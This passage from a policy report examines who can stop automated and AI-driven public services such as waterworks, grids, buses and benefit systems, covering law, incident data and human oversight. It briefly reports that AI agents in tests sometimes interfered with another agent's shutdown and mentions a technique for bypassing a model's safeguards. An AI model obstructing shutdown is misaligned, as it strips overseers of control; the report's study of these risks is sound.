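|---|---|---|
| Public owner | Ownership, or the operating contract | Give orders, and sometimes nothing more |
| Operator | The operating contract | Switch equipment to manual, or unplug a local connection |
| Vendor | The software licence and support contract | Update, lock or disable the software from a distance |
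| Cloud or model provider | Its terms of service | Suspend an account, or withdraw a model from every customer |
| Higher level of government | Statute, including laws unrelated to the service | Order any of the others to act |

The public owner often has the strongest legal right to switch a system off but the least technical ability to do it. A vendor may be able to interrupt the service in seconds, even if it has no right to.

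The ability to switch a system off is even more divided with AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools and other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Several companies usually control these places, and a halt at any one of them is partial. If the model provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If the utility cuts off one tool, the agent may try another route. Halting the agent at any of these places also doesn't recall a work order it has already sent. For utilities, this matters mainly with the few AI tools that can write to other systems.

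### Buses, trains and a withdrawn model

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two of its buses in a disused mine to shut out mobile networks, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025). Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive software updates over the air, but a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong could. Yutong could also reach the control system for that bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

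Yutong rejects this, saying that nobody can manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). But that does not fully answer Ruter, because a bus that loses battery power will stop without anyone using the brakes. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that Yutong also says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and only for comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Even if this is accurate, Ruter was asking what the connection would allow if Yutong's practice changed. Ruter did not accuse Yutong of ever having stopped a bus. Some press accounts went well beyond Ruter's findings, including one German outlet's claim that someone in China could control 850 Norwegian buses.

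The Yutong bus has only one link to the outside world, so staff can easily cut off the maker's access by removing the SIM card, according to Bus-News. Ruter is also building firewalls and delaying the signals to each bus so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. However, a disconnected bus receives no security fixes. Ruter's experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter also expects newer buses to be harder to isolate because makers are integrating their systems more closely.

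In 2022, Lower Silesian Railways, a regional public railway in Poland, sent several trains made by Newag to an independent workshop for a major service. Afterwards the trains would not start. The workshop hired security researchers from Dragon Sector, who copied and analysed the trains' software. In December 2023 they reported that it immobilised a train under certain conditions, for example when the train had stood for a long time at the coordinates of a rival workshop. Newag denies putting any such lock in its software and has taken the researchers to court. If the researchers are right, Newag kept the power to stop trains that the railway was legally entitled to run and to have repaired by a workshop of its choice.

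A government may also order a vendor to stop a system for reasons unrelated to the public service that uses it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Perez reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. The company believed the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and disputed that such a narrow finding justified a recall. It then trained a filter to block the technique, and access returned in stages until 1 July.

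Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption but named no public service among them. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few services could have come to depend on it, and the company's other models stayed available. Mythos 5 is a harder case because its users were a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Losing a tool that was good at finding software flaws would not by itself interrupt water or electricity supplies. But a utility that had built its repair dispatch around either model would have had one evening to find a replacement.

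### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for stopping "high-risk" AI systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. One entry covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen describe safety components as parts whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. Another entry covers AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. Most fixed automation, such as a relay that can cut off a whole district, falls outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote.

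Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the utility or agency that operates the system, to monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, a national body that polices products on sale.

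Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

Many systems will not have to comply until even later. If a controller model reached the market before the deadline, the duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers later units of the same model. A private utility could therefore buy a controller without a compliant stop function in 2029 if the maker sold the first unit in early 2027 and has not significantly changed the design. The 2024 Act set a final date of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but a privately owned utility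 may not count as one.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Its preamble ties a "safety function" to the purpose the provider gives the system, and excludes AI intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience. A vendor that markets a traffic controller as a way to reduce delay might argue that the controller has no safety function, even if a fault could cause collisions.

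### Who may order a stop, and who may restart

The Act gives the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the market surveillance authority each a part in stopping a system. Only the authority is public, and Perez points out that it has no power over the stop button. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. This procedure suits a defective product sold across Europe better than an emergency such as a waterworks overdosing chlorine. A city council cannot order a stop under these provisions unless the city is the deployer.

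The deployer decides whether a risk justifies suspending the system. It judges the risk against the provider's instructions, often without any independent means of finding the fault. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first, then the authority. The provider then has up to fifteen days to report the incident, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

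Residents have very little leverage. They can complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure.

A city that adapts a purchased system can take on duties that it cannot perform. Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original developer must then cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access. Perez argues that the duty to act can therefore move to the party less able to stop the system.

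The rules on restarting are even less detailed. The Act does not define a safe state, name anyone who may approve a return to service, or specify what evidence that person would need. By default, the decision falls to a deployer under pressure to restore normal service and a provider with an interest in defending its product. Perez proposes that an emergency stop order give its reasons, expire after a short time unless the authority renews it, and name who may certify that the conditions for restarting are met. A council could write similar terms into its next contract without new legislation.

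### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

Montana's Right to Compute Act requires only a policy document from those who use AI to control critical infrastructure. The original bill, from January 2025, would have required them to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a plan, with a fallback, for running the facility without the AI. An amended copy, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), shows the deleted words beside the new ones.

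Legislators removed both duties before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. The final provision, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy, but only after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, and a plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The title in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still includes "requiring shutdowns", so the act is easily mistaken for a shutdown law. The act's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, complained that most states were regulating AI out of fear and that the result was "unfair to business", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

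The act may also make a local shutdown rule harder to defend. It lets government restrict the private use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed one such interest as ensuring that officials or operators could shut down AI-run infrastructure and return it to human control. The list in the final law, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, mentions only the development of a risk management policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a county could still argue that a private water company needs a stop button to protect public health, but it can no longer make the easier argument that the law itself names shutdown as a compelling interest. The act is less of an obstacle for a city that owns its waterworks, since it protects private use.

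### Forty instruments, seven binding

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks, and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures and two Korean acts.

Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older of the Korean acts provide for stopping a system in operation. The other laws mostly apply to a service or a licence. California's, for instance, requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The older Korean act lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.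 Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no organisation supports it. He rates Vietnam's division of responsibilities as the most complete. Developers and providers there must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can require a suspension.

The count probably understates governments' powers over infrastructure. Perez left out laws regulating older activities that now involve AI, such as the Texas transport code, which lets the state suspend the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle. Similarly, a regulator that can order a water company to stop supplying unsafe water does not need a law about AI. But the company that receives such an order still has to be able to carry it out.

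### What a community needs to have in hand

The council already had the legal right to stop the controller that Friday evening, so better law would not have helped the town. In Perez's study of AI incidents, too, the missing element behind physical harms was usually technical. The town lacked access to the controller, people who knew what to do next, and a way to manage without the vendor. These resources would also protect it against an unwanted stop, which was the danger with the buses, the trains and the withdrawn models.

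More than one person on the town's side needs administrator credentials, the passwords and keys that let a person change settings and shut out other users, including the vendor. In July 2008 an engineer named Terry Childs refused for twelve days to give San Francisco the passwords to its own fibre network, even after police had jailed him. The network kept running, but the city could not manage it until he gave the passwords to the mayor.

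Each extra copy of a credential gives thieves another place to find it. Perez warns that sharing the power to stop a system more widely gives impostors more chances, and wants systems to verify both the command and the sender's authority to give it. He also proposes that physical equipment have a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. At a waterworks, a locked switch that can only move the pumps to their fallback settings would be safer to share than a login that gives full access to the system.

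The person who switches a system off also has to know what will happen next. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulations and exercises, because stress and information overload impair judgement in a crisis. The Polish workshop had to find its experts after the trains had failed. A small town cannot keep a control engineer on duty every night, but several towns could share one or pay an independent firm to be on call.

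After a stop, the town will eventually want to correct the fault and use the controller again. It needs the source code, the human-readable text of the program, to do this without the vendor. Many vendors refuse to hand this over but may agree to escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy and releases it if the vendor goes bankrupt or abandons the product. The deposited copy may be out of date, or lack the tools that turn the code into a working program. Some controllers also accept only software with the maker's cryptographic signature, so the town would need the signing key or a way to install its own. For a learned model, the deposit must include the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, and preferably the training data. A company that rents the same model to millions of customers is unlikely to deposit those parameters for one town.

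A service that relies on a rented model therefore needs a replacement for it. A fallback such as manual dosing may keep a waterworks running for days or weeks, but a town with no other option will eventually have to accept the vendor's terms. To replace the controller, the town needs its operating data in a format that other products can read, a contract that lets it leave, and money in reserve. Perez would make utilities legally responsible for maintaining a defined minimum service, such as enough capacity to keep water supplied, while an AI system is down. He finds no such duty in existing law.

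All this costs money, including vendor fees, so it makes sense to spend most on services where shutting the system down badly, or failing to shut it down, could hurt people quickly, and to accept dependence on the vendor for a parking app. To find out what it lacks at the waterworks, the town could disconnect the vendor for a planned hour, with the manual settings ready, and see what its own staff can still do.

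## Do stops and human overrides work in practice?

A planned hour without the vendor is fairly safe because the staff have the manual settings ready. An unplanned stop can kill people, even when those who make it follow their instructions. Perez recounts how, on the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, not knowing that it was helping to hold the train in place. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

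### Four kinds of stop

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, typified by an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent. For each, he asks what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

| | What can people stop? | Who may stop it? | What evidence is enough? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A danger that anyone can see | Anyone's |
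| Chemical plant | The process, but only in a set order | Trained operators; regulators and courts | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Certified experts and officials |
| Railway | One train, in coordination with the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act on it | Signals defined in rule books | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agent | Parts of the system, but not what it has already done | Several companies, each for its own part | Mostly the companies' own judgement | Divided among companies and users |

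Even a control as simple as an escalator's stop button can fail because nobody presses it. On 27 February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man by his clothes. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign worked, but it was cheap. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The fear has some basis, since one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in a year.

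Most automated public services are harder to stop safely than an escalator. If waterworks staff stop only the dosing pump, water keeps flowing without disinfectant. If they stop the flow as well, the pressure falls and dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes. In a power grid, disconnecting one overloaded line shifts its current to other lines, which can then overload too. Anyone with the right login can halt benefit software immediately, but claimants still owe rent when their payments stop. A safer stop would block new suspensions and debt notices while claimants kept receiving the same amount as last month.

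Chemical plants have the most experience with stops that are themselves dangerous. Their engineers plan the order of a shutdown in advance and build in several layers of protection, including alarms for the operators, an automatic shutdown system with its own sensors and valves, and relief valves in case that system fails. Attackers have targeted these protections. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

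The person who notices a danger is often not the person allowed to stop the plant. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. A waterworks could adopt the same rule, so that a night-shift worker who smells chlorine could recommend a shutdown. But the operator also has to believe the warning. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control-room staff attributed alarms for high pressure in the pipes to a familiar, harmless problem. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

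A rail passenger who raises the alarm also needs a response. If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, a modern train keeps going and the driver decides where to stop, because passengers can leave more safely at a platform than in a tunnel. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response, and about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out on to the track. A city that asks residents to report a dangerous junction should tell them at once that somebody has received the report.

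The evidence required for a stop should depend on how much harm the stop would do. In March 2019 aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause, and the US regulator let each aircraft fly again only after it had received specified corrections. The US grounding lasted twenty months, but passengers could take other planes. A town with only one waterworks cannot shut it down for that long, so it needs either stronger evidence before a full stop or a fallback that limits the harm.

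An AI agent may also obstruct a stop or override. According to Financial Express, researchers reported in September 2026 that AI agents sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown in tests, although this does not show that today's systems would resist a real shutdown.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. His copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The questions covered whether AI was central to the harm, whether a stop would have been feasible, and what had stopped the system, if anything. Perez resolved the models' disagreements by rules he had fixed before applying them to the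 whole set, and decided the contested cases about agents and physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, the most common stop was a company withdrawing its own product (76 cases), followed by orders from government agencies (58), court orders (41), cut-offs by a platform or cloud provider (34) and technical stops inside the system, popularly known as "kill switches" (32).

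Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had one available and did not use it. He calls the gap in the other 632 legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make others use them, and technical if someone would first have had to build the means.

| Type of harm | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
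|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a typical example of a legal gap. American courts kept using its scores for years after critics documented errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 illustrates a typical technical gap. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, so no automatic stop could have worked without better detection.

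For benefit systems, these results suggest that a community should first settle who has the authority to stop them. The results are much weaker evidence about power and water, and it would be rash to apply them to equipment such as chlorine pumps, because most of the 51 technical gaps behind physical harm involved other kinds of technology. Chatbots and similar systems accounted for 18, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, vehicles for 15 and robots for 9. The remaining 9 included navigation apps and missile defences.

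The database collects things that went wrong, and an operator who switches off a faulty controller in time rarely makes the news, so the 80% figure can't be read as the share of attempts to stop a system that fail. A stop can also count toward the other 20% even if it comes very late. One of the court-ordered stops concerns Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent benefit recipients automated notices of debts that many did not owe. By the time the court ruled in November 2019, the scheme had been running for about three years and the government had already stopped using the disputed method.

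The classification is uncertain too. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' labels matched in 80% of cases for what had stopped the system, but in only 60% for whether a stop was feasible. The 60% corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases in which the labels had matched and changed five of them. He has no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps, which depends heavily on his rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps. The margin of 506 to 126 would probably remain despite ordinary mistakes, but it might not under a different rule for deepfakes.

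It is mildly encouraging that 32% of the systems that acted with little supervision were stopped, compared with 18% of the simplest tools. Perez cannot tell whether institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or whether these machines are more dangerous. The system resisted in only two cases in the whole set.

### Can people supervise a machine?

Neither engineers nor legislators can easily fix the problem of the 340 unused stops. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing and go around if the approach becomes unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Perez reports that pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They have the training, authority and controls to go around, but most such landings end well, so carrying on seems reasonable each time. A waterworks operator who has seen a hundred false alarms has much the same reason not to stop the system.

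Supervising an automated system is also difficult. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject the output even when it is right. People lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver to monitor the car and brake, a task that most people do badly. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company. Some legal scholars call a person in this position a "liability sponge", because she takes the blame for a system that others designed.

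Many governments nevertheless rely on this kind of supervision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for it. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others stress that staff may depart from its advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from the research that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. He also argues that the rules do harm, because they make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. The Canadian directive, one of his examples, reserves high-risk decisions for people, so if he is right, it depends on unreliable oversight where mistakes would do the most damage.

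Green may be too pessimistic about experts, because many of the experiments tested people who had little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments with AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by working faster, and gave them tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Some experts did show bias on realistic tasks, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

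But professional experience does not fully solve the problem. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. Someone who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice a bias that appears only across hundreds.

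A little knowledge of AI may even make human oversight worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could change their answer after seeing an AI system's advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those who knew a little tended to trust it too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US army's academy, to compare future officers with the general public. Utilities could run a similar check on their own staff before applying such findings to them, although a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a night shift with forty alarms sounding.

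Green would require an agency to justify an automated system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and would bar the agency from using the system until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Requiring this for every office tool could create a backlog like San Diego's, but it is reasonable to demand evidence wherever an agency's case for a system depends on a person catching its mistakes. The test need not be expensive. Airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons among the real bags and record whether the screener notices. A benefits office could likewise slip 50 wrong recommendations into 1,000 practice cases. If it found that caseworkers had caught only ten, it would know that they had missed four out of five errors they were supposed to catch.

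This test works only for errors that a reviewer can recognise. In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026), a management professor, argues that many troubling results come from systems that work as designed. In his invented city, software coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. No single decision is clearly wrong, so a reviewer at the end of the process has nothing to reject. Before the city buys such a system, Santoro would set limits on what it may optimise. He would also have it pause automatically when its results leave an expected range.

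### A right to override, with numbers attached

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, describes in more detail how such a pause could work. The proposal covers electricity, heating in public buildings and traffic signals, and has three levels. At the first, a duty engineer may stop the algorithm for up to four hours if there is immediate danger. At the second, a designated city official may pause it for up to 72 hours when measurements show that it is treating people unfairly, blocking access or giving poor service. At the third, a standing civic board with community members may pause it for up to 30 days if the harm is serious, persistent or built into the system. Any resident may ask for an override, but at the upper two levels only the official or the board can grant one.

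The main measurement is a *disparity ratio*. For load shedding, it compares the share of its electricity demand that a protected group loses with the share that everyone else loses:

disparity ratio = (group's lost electricity ÷ group's demand) ÷ (others' lost electricity ÷ others' demand)

Mushkani suggests a trigger ratio of 1.2, which is reached, for example, if customers with medical needs lose 12% of the electricity they want and everyone else loses 10%. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a lower one means the protected group does better than the rest. Other triggers include 30 minutes without accessible service in a day and a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours. He presents these numbers as examples for each community to adjust.

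When a measurement crosses its trigger, the system logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned, switches to a fallback, and starts a timer and a review. Staff may use only fallbacks they have tested in drills and simulations. For electricity, the fallback rotates power cuts, limits the disparity between groups, exempts clinics and lifts, and runs the grid from a fixed list of contingencies without machine learning. For heating, it keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24°C. For traffic, it returns to a fixed timetable with a walk signal in every cycle and priority for buses.

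Mushkani tried this in three computer simulations. In the first, a shortage forces power cuts over 24 hours. In the second, older people use a community centre until 22:00 but the heating turns down at 20:00. The third models a grid of 16 junctions with pedestrians and a bus route.

| Simulation | Measure | Ordinary controller | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
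| Load shedding | Total electricity cut | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Heating | Hours of discomfort for older visitors | 2 | 0 |
| Heating | Energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Traffic | Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Traffic | Mean deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The load-shedding figures imply that the protected customers, who accounted for about a quarter of demand, bore 65% of the cuts under the ordinary controller and 19% with the override. But all the data are synthetic, and much of this result follows from the set-up. Mushkani gave the ordinary controller costs that put the protected group at a disadvantage. His fallback forbids a ratio above 1.2 at every step, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.2 over any period in which the fallback is active. He also held the total cut constant to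 isolate the effect on fairness, so the simulation could not have shown that the override causes more blackouts. He doesn't report the cost in money, which was the main objection to the protective rule in the invented town.

The other two simulations are a little more informative, because the size of the override's side effects could vary. Keeping the older visitors warm took 1% more energy, and shortening pedestrian waits increased drivers' delay by 12%. Many councils would accept that trade-off, though it might be worse in a real city with heavier traffic.

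A city using the disparity ratio would have to decide what period to measure it over. In the invented town, the least-cost rule cuts off South completely and no one else, so the formula divides by zero. The same happens in the first half-hour of a perfectly fair rotation if it begins in South. Measured every few minutes, the ratio would trigger an override during almost every rotation, but measured over a day, it might not do so until the power was back on.

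The city would also have to decide whether a person or the machine switches to the fallback. Mushkani's algorithm applies the fallback as soon as a measurement crosses its trigger, but his policy text requires a decision by the official or the board at the second and third levels. An automatic switch avoids the hesitation that leaves so many stops unused. But a faulty sensor can then trigger a switch from a good controller to a cruder one, and a fixed traffic timetable could be a poor choice during an evacuation. A reasonable compromise is to switch automatically where the fallback is nearly as good as the normal controller, as with the heating, and to ask a person first where it is much worse.

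### Running the service by hand

When every automated option has failed, people may have to run the service themselves. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. At one, staff watched the attackers move the cursor across a screen and open circuit breakers, but could not regain control. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. The companies then had to run their networks with limited automation for months.

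The power companies recovered quickly because their substations still had manual switches and they had enough people who knew how to use them. A company that had removed the switches to save on maintenance would have taken longer to restore power.

A much smaller attack hit the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, on 25 November 2023. Hackers whom the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over a controller at a booster station that keeps up the water pressure in two nearby townships. The controller was connected to the internet, and many devices of that type still had their factory password. An alarm alerted the staff, who took the system offline and ran the station by hand. CISA reported no known risk to the drinking water. About a week later, a similar attack on a small water scheme in County Mayo, Ireland, left some 180 households without water for two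 days.

In Aliquippa the staff had to take over only one station. Suppose a town's waterworks has twelve pumping stations, each needing one person around the clock when the automation is off. With three shifts a day, the town has 36 shifts to fill daily. If it employs nine operators who each work one shift a day, they can keep only three stations running. Neighbouring towns could lend staff after a local breakdown, but not if a faulty update from a shared vendor disrupted all the towns' systems at once.

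The operators also need to remember how to do the job. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, automation takes away the easy work that keeps people in practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases for which they most need that practice.

Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. In medicine, a 2025 study covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients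 before it was introduced and in 22% a few months afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

If operators lose skills the way pilots do, a drill in which they only turn a valve tests the skill they are least likely to have lost. A more useful drill would be to switch off the controller and the screens and have the shift work out from the gauges how much water is in the tanks, where it is going and which pump to start next. The town should do this on a mild day with full reservoirs, and keep an engineer beside the controller to switch it back on if the operators make a mistake.

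## How much time does an emergency leave for a public decision?

A town can pick a mild day for a drill, but it cannot choose when a real emergency starts or how long it has to respond. Whether a public body can decide in time comes down to a simple comparison:

time to detect + time to convene + time to decide + time to carry out < time until serious harm

The clock starts when the problem begins, even if nobody has noticed it yet. The time to carry out a decision includes any delay before it has a physical effect, such as the hours crews spend driving to valves. If the four times on the left add up to more than the time on the right, the decision comes too late.

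### A council that must give a day's notice

The Brown Act, California's open-meetings law for local government, requires a council to give at least 24 hours' public notice of a special meeting. The notice must list the business, and the council may not discuss anything else. A majority of members also may not settle the matter beforehand through a chain of calls or messages.

Suppose a main pump fails in a Californian town, leaving 36 hours of water in the reservoir. The council has to decide whose water to ration. Staff need two hours to work out what happened. The clerk needs an hour to send the meeting notice, and the required 24 hours must then pass before the council can meet. The council debates for three hours, and crews take eight hours to close valves by hand. That makes 38 hours, two more than the town has.

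The act lets the council meet sooner in emergencies that severely impair public health or safety. It must give one hour's notice to local media that have asked to be notified, or less in a dire emergency such as a terrorist attack. If the clerk takes an hour to reach the members, the total falls to 15 hours.

The town could also make time for an ordinary special meeting by installing valves that staff can close remotely. If that cut eight hours of work to one, the total would be 31 hours, less than the estimated 36 hours that the reservoir will last. Automation can therefore give a council more time to deliberate. But if residents fill their baths when they hear the news, and water use rises by a fifth, the reservoir will last only 30 hours and the special meeting will again be too late.

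### Spain and Portugal: 27 seconds

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that let the voltage rise too fast. Generators disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high. Many of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more to disconnect.

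The table adds some earlier times from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The time of the order for the gas plant comes from the trade publication Enlit World.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | The voltage starts to vary noticeably |
| 12:03 | Power begins to swing back and forth across the grid, and staff act to damp the swings |
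| About 12:26 | Staff order a gas plant to start, which will take 90 minutes |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16–17 | Another 1,655 MW disconnect in the south-west and in Segovia |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses |

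The collapse came 27 seconds after the first of these large disconnections, which left no time for a vote. Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but did not prevent the collapse, because it responds to falling frequency and the underlying problem was high voltage. Cutting off customers tends to make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage.

The first strong swing came at 12:03, half an hour before the blackout. Red Eléctrica's staff used that time to follow an agreed protocol, which included sending less power to France. These steps damped the swings but also raised the voltage. Staff had disconnected some reactors, devices that lower the voltage, because the swings had pulled it down. They could reconnect these only by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

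A faster decision would not have brought the gas plant online in time either, because getting it ready would have taken longer than the time left before the blackout. If someone had ordered it to start at 12:03, it would have been ready at 13:33, an hour after the blackout.

Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing at noon could have predicted what followed. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the panel's chart marks the first significant voltage variations at 10:30. But even two hours' warning would have been of little use to a parliament, because nobody yet knew what it should decide.

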